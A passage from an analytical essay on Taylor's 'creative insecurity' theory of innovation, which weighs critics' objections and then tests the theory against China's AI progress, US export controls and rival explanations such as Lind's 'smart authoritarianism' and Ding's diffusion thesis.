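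Finally, Robbins argues that a government reorganizing its economy in response to a foreign threat should leave ample records, and complains that Taylor's book doesn't provide them. This seems too strong, given Israel's military technology units and the even better documented American response to Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Taylor cites the acceleration of American research that followed, and within a year the United States had created both NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA. These examples show that fear can lead a government to fund research, but not that it made interest groups give up their resistance, which is the harder part of Taylor's mechanism.

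Robbins offers an alternative explanation for the United States, taken from the political scientist Linda Weiss. Americans distrust government intervention in the economy but make an exception for the military, so innovation programmes accumulate in the national security departments. Trade rules encourage this too, because they exempt military procurement. Still, this explanation seems quite close to Taylor's, since it also relies on foreign danger to make research spending politically acceptable.

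Robbins also suggests that the response to a threat might come more from society than from the state. A firm that fears losing a foreign supplier has reason to develop a substitute whatever its government does. Lehrer, reviewing the book in the *Journal of Social Policy*, also wants more attention paid to trust and social ties. In Taylor's account of Israel, people moving between business and government created trust between the two. A country without such trust might respond to the same threat with hoarding or capital flight.

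### The danger of manufacturing threats

Because the theory concerns perceived threats, an invented threat should spur innovation as much as a real one while people believe in it. A leader might therefore try to frighten a country into innovating. Allen's review in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, stresses that Taylor warns against inventing threats for this purpose.

Robbins doubts that a warning is enough, and wants the idea kept "far from the realm of policy". He argues that public insecurity usually produces protectionism and favours for well-connected industries, which are bad for innovation, and that people may conclude that belligerence is good for the economy. Taylor's work on foreign ties gives another reason for caution, because a government that picks quarrels abroad endangers the student exchanges, foreign investment and imported machinery through which its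 engineers learn.

In 2025 the theory was part of a case for reform in Canada, where American tariffs had made dependence on the United States look dangerous. But Taylor's data rank Canada among the world's most innovative countries over several decades when it faced no comparable threat. Canada may need reform for other reasons, and its position may have slipped since Taylor's figures end. It would also be an unusual test of creative insecurity, because the United States is both the cause of the alarm and the source of most of Canada's foreign technology and investment.

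## Can an authoritarian China keep up in AI?

Taylor's theory implies that autocracy alone won't keep China from the frontier of artificial intelligence (AI), but he does not seem to have published a forecast of whether China will get there. At *The Politics of Innovation*, a 2018 event held by the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), he remarked that countries need not be "like America or Japan or China" to get ahead, which treats China as a success without explaining it. Taylor (2025) lists a 2019 Chinese translation of the book among his publications but nothing about AI, and most of the recent ones are about American presidents. The published descriptions of his 2022 interview on unSILOed and his 2024 interview with UNECE, a United Nations economic commission, mention neither China nor AI. ITIF invited him back for a panel on the theory, *Creative Insecurity*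 (2025), but it was about Canada. Any application of the theory to Chinese AI is therefore someone else's, and Taylor might not accept it.

### How far behind is China?

Chinese models have followed American ones closely without overtaking them. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of what a model can do. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

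China is strongest in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, by far the largest such model yet. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, another Chinese model. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A Mozilla report gives the same figure for Chinese open-weight models and finds them much cheaper to use, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

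Many reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent, Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 per cent. These figures can't all come from the same tests, so they don't form a single trend.

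Percentages also make a gap look small when both models do well. If an American model answers 97 out of 100 questions correctly and a Chinese one answers 94, the gap is about 3 per cent, but the Chinese model makes twice as many mistakes. A lag in months is easier to interpret, because it is how long users of Chinese models must wait for what American models can already do.

In the most recent news, from late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months. He attributes this to American export controls, immature Chinese chips and software, and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on a better one's answers. A nine-month lag would still be within the range of the past three years. On this record, China has kept up at a distance of several months, but it is unclear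 whether it can continue to do so or take the lead.

### Does China innovate out of fear?

Aum and Wang, both of Georgia Tech, have applied creative insecurity to China most directly. They hypothesized that China's push for innovation is defensive and grows when threats from abroad outweigh those at home. They counted diplomatic threats as well as military and economic ones.

Taylor measures results, using citation-weighted patents, whereas Aum and Wang measured effort, using changes in China's innovation policies and R&D intensity (the share of national income spent on research and development). According to Georgia Tech's *What Drives China's Innovation Efforts in the Science and Technology Fields?*, Aum and Wang argue that this is a more direct test of how a government responds to threats. That seems right for the first half of Taylor's mechanism, in which frightened leaders pay for research,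 but their measure can't test the second half, in which the money produces important inventions.

The results were mixed. China increased its efforts when external threats outweighed internal ones. But its R&D intensity also rose at times when external threats were falling and internal security was stable. Under Taylor's formula, effort should fall in such periods.

Aum and Wang therefore added a second motive, "creative ambition", which means pursuing innovation to gain power and influence abroad. Aum's example is the Strategic Emerging Industries programme, which China launched in 2010 to develop 20 new industries, including biotechnology and next-generation information technology. China chose fields without entrenched incumbents, where it had a chance to take the lead.

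This example suggests another explanation, closer to Taylor's own thinking. He thinks a country needs fear mainly to overcome resistance from people who stand to lose from new technology. Few people stand to lose from an industry with no incumbents, so a government can promote it without being afraid of anyone. Large language models were also a new industry that threatened few people, at least until they began to replace workers.

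I find creative ambition plausible but difficult to test. Combined with insecurity, it can explain any rise in research effort, whether or not foreign threats are growing. Only a fall in effort would count against the combined theory, and China has hardly had one. Its R&D spending rose from about 0.9 per cent of GDP in 2000 to about 2.5 per cent in the early 2020s. The share rose almost every year, in safe periods and dangerous ones, perhaps just because China was getting richer. To separate the two motives, researchers would need evidence of what Chinese leaders feared and wanted that doesn't come from their research budgets.

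### Scoring China

Taylor left China out of his chart of threat balance, but most of his six conditions are easy to look up. These figures are from the early 2020s:

| Taylor's condition | China | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|
| Labour strikes | About 1,500 recorded protests by workers in 2024; no independent unions | Unclear |
| Economic inequality | Gini index of about 0.47 for income, 0.36 for consumption | Domestic or neutral |
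| Imported food and energy | Over 70 per cent of crude oil and over 80 per cent of soybeans, but little of its coal, rice or wheat | Mixed |
| Foreign conflict | War with Vietnam in 1979, deadly border clash with India in 2020, standing dispute over Taiwan | External |
| Recent civil war | None since the Communist victory in 1949 | External |
| Military dictatorship opposed to science | No | External |

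The Gini index measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. China's statistics office publishes a higher figure for the country than the World Bank does. China is more unequal than the United States by the statistics office's figure but less unequal by the World Bank's, though the American figure is for income.

Taylor's conditions also omit China's dependence on imported chips, which is probably its most serious economic vulnerability. In most recent years China has spent more on imported chips than on imported crude oil, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. For AI, chip imports matter far more than soybean imports. Counting them would move China towards the external end of the scale.

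Domestic tension is harder to judge. China Labour Bulletin, the Hong Kong group that counted the 1,500 protests, knew it was finding only a fraction of them, and it closed in 2025. A government that censors news and bans independent unions will have few recorded strikes whether its workers are content or furious. But Taylor's definition is about what leaders perceive, and China's leaders act as if they see a good deal of danger at home. In several years of the 2010s they spent more on public security than on the military, although the security budget also pays for ordinary policing.

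Suppose China's external threat is 8 out of 10. If domestic tension means open conflict, China might score 3 for it, and creative insecurity is 8 − 3 = +5. If it means how much leaders fear their own population, China might score 9, and creative insecurity is 8 − 9 = −1. The theory predicts that China will be among the world's most innovative countries under the first definition and stagnate under the second. Both are reasonable readings of Taylor, so the theory makes no firm forecast for China until somebody decides how to score a country that represses conflict.

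Research on facial recognition suggests that domestic tension can increase innovation, which is a further difficulty for Taylor's theory. *AI-tocracy*, by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023), compared unrest across China with local governments' purchases of AI. After unrest, local governments bought more facial recognition technology, and the purchases made later unrest less likely. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software, including products for commercial customers.

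Beraja and colleagues agree with Taylor that rulers' fears can drive innovation and that an autocracy can innovate, but they disagree with him about which fears do so. Taylor could answer that surveillance is a special case, since it strengthens the ruler and takes little from powerful interest groups, so nobody powerful has a reason to block it. This answer is fairly good, but it means we can infer less about AI in general from facial recognition. A chatbot that can discuss anything is a risk to a censor, and its makers have to work to keep it from discussing some subjects.

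### Export controls raise the threat and cut the ties

Taylor's work implies that American export controls could both help and hinder Chinese innovation. The controls are an economic threat from abroad, which should make China's leaders more willing to pay for research and override opposition. But they also cut some of the foreign ties through which engineers learn, and those ties reliably predicted innovation in Taylor's regressions.

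Taylor has not estimated the two effects together, so we can't tell from his theory which is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of threat adds 1 unit of innovation, each unit of foreign ties adds 2, and the controls add 4 units of threat. If the controls also remove 1 unit of ties, the net effect is 4 − 2 = +2, and they help China. If they remove 3 units, the net effect is 4 − 6 = −2, and they hurt it.

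The two effects probably differ in timing. Controls cut off a Chinese company's access to a machine or its foreign technicians at once, but a new research programme takes years to produce a substitute. So the theory is consistent with controls hurting China at first and helping it later, if they help at all.

The October 2022 controls hit dealings with foreign suppliers of advanced equipment harder than any other channel for tacit knowledge that Taylor lists, because they covered the machines that make advanced chips and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make such chips. They mostly didn't restrict published papers or openly available software. This suggests that controls should do more damage to China's chip industry than to its ability to design models.

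The evidence from 2026 roughly fits. ChinaTechNews reported that, according to Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, American laboratories rely on plentiful Nvidia chips to push performance as far as possible, while Chinese companies take a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance. But progress in models eventually depends on chips, because training a better model usually takes more computing power. Distillation is also a kind of foreign tie, since it lets Chinese engineers learn from American models without meeting an American. This tie never appeared in Taylor's data, and China will lose it if American companies manage to stop distillation.

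Beijing has responded to the danger. According to ITIF (2025), a 2022 policy known as Document 79 set a 2027 deadline for ending dependence on Western information technology. Tan (2026), in *China's economic security growth model and implications for the US-China security dilemma*, argues that national security increasingly underlies Chinese economic policy, including an industrial strategy based on self-reliant innovation. This is what a creatively insecure government should do. But the chip controls did not start this effort, though they may have made it more urgent. China announced Made in China 2025, its best-known plan for technological leadership, in 2015, seven years before the controls.

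Chinese advances had also brought American AI policy to a crossroads by July 2026, according to Chow (2026) in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* If better Chinese models lead to tighter controls, China's own innovation causes some of the foreign threat it faces. Brummer found the same two-way influence between threats and innovation across many countries. Aum thinks insecurity and ambition drive both China and the United States.

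Nobody knows how Chinese AI would have done without the controls. The gap narrowed up to October 2026, but it might have closed completely without them, so the narrowing doesn't show that the controls failed, let alone that they helped China.

### Other explanations of China's rise

The political scientist Jennifer Lind (2025) attributes China's success to how its rulers govern. *How China achieved innovation without freedom* starts from what Samuel Huntington called the king's dilemma. An autocrat who keeps tight control stifles innovation, while one who lets people and information move freely may lose power. Lind argues that China escaped the dilemma through "smart authoritarianism", which combines political control with selective openness and borrows from Singapore.

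Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025), also by Lind, describes how this works. The government invested in education and research, let students and scientists join foreign networks, and welcomed foreign companies that brought technology with them. It tolerated private businesses and fairly good universities under party oversight. It often controls information by slowing access to it or burying it under other material instead of banning it. In 2025 China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, ahead of France, Germany and Japan.

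Lind and Taylor agree that democracy is not necessary for innovation, and both emphasize foreign ties. Lind adds that autocracies are not better at innovation than democracies, and Taylor's theory doesn't imply that they are. They differ over why a government chooses policies that promote innovation. Taylor argues that foreign danger leads it to do so, while fear of domestic rivals gets in the way. Lind argues that the ruling party always worries about its survival at home, but skilful rulers find ways to innovate anyway.

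Lind's theory handles China's domestic politics better than simply subtracting domestic tensions from external threats does, but it also has a problem. China began a crackdown on its technology companies in 2020, which destroyed a great deal of wealth, and eased it from 2023. Lind says that smart authoritarianism allows for both tightening and loosening. If so, we need a way to recognize a smart authoritarian's mistakes before we know their results.

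Competition between Chinese companies may matter as much as the party's methods. *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) names Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba among the companies closing the gap. Taylor told unSILOed that without competition, scientists and companies protect their turf and stagnate. A threatened government's response therefore matters as well as its fear, because it could lose the advantage of competition by picking a single national champion.

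David Karpa, Torben Klarl and Michael Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, are more favourable to the institutionalists. They find that authoritarian institutions still harm innovation, other things being equal. But they think autocracy may help research in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, because government surveillance produces very large datasets. They leave open which effect will be larger. Taylor would accept that an autocracy can succeed in AI but would dispute that autocracy generally harms innovation, since his own regressions found that democracy had little effect.

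The data advantage looks less important now than it did in 2021. Surveillance footage is useful for recognizing faces, but the leading models of 2026 learn mainly from text and computer code, and from practice on tasks whose results a computer can check. Their development is limited more by the supply of chips and skilled engineers than by surveillance data. China has the engineers. Lind notes that it produces more science and engineering doctorates than any other country, and that most of DeepSeek's engineers trained in China. Having this talent at home also makes the loss of foreign ties less damaging than it was for Taiwan in the 1970s.

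Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or AI, makes a country powerful when it spreads through the whole economy, which can take decades. Ding therefore thinks that the contest to build the best AI model is mostly the wrong one to watch. In the early twentieth century, Germany led in much of the most advanced science, but the United States gained more because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to use. Ding considers China much better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

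Like Ding, Taylor counts adapting established technology as innovation and wants governments to repair network failures. But Ding relies on education and training systems to explain who succeeds, and Taylor considers domestic institutions of that kind secondary.

Open-weight models could help China with its weakness in spreading AI through its economy, since a factory or hospital can run them cheaply and adapt them to its own work. The Chinese government is also promoting AI in industrial automation, logistics and finance. But anyone can download the open-weight models, so they may speed up the spread of AI in India or Germany just as much.

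### Per-person rates and total resources

Taylor explains how innovative a country is for its size, but leadership in AI may depend on its total resources. China has about 1.4 billion people and the United States about 340 million. If Americans produced four times as much AI innovation per person, the two countries would produce roughly the same amount. China could therefore be a mid-level innovator by Taylor's measure and still build the world's best model. Being large also lets a country concentrate on one field, as the Soviet Union did with rockets.

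China leads the United States on some national totals and trails on others. According to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index, the United States had $285.9 billion of private AI investment and 50 notable models to China's 30, while China published 41 per cent of the top papers. China's lead in papers suggests it has plenty of talent, so money and advanced chips are the more likely bottlenecks. A frightened government can supply money much faster than it can supply chips.

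Taylor also measures innovation rates over decades, while the lead in AI is a matter of months and can shift with one new model or one change in export rules. If the 2022 controls made China more innovative in Taylor's sense, the effect might not be visible in citation-weighted patents until the 2030s.
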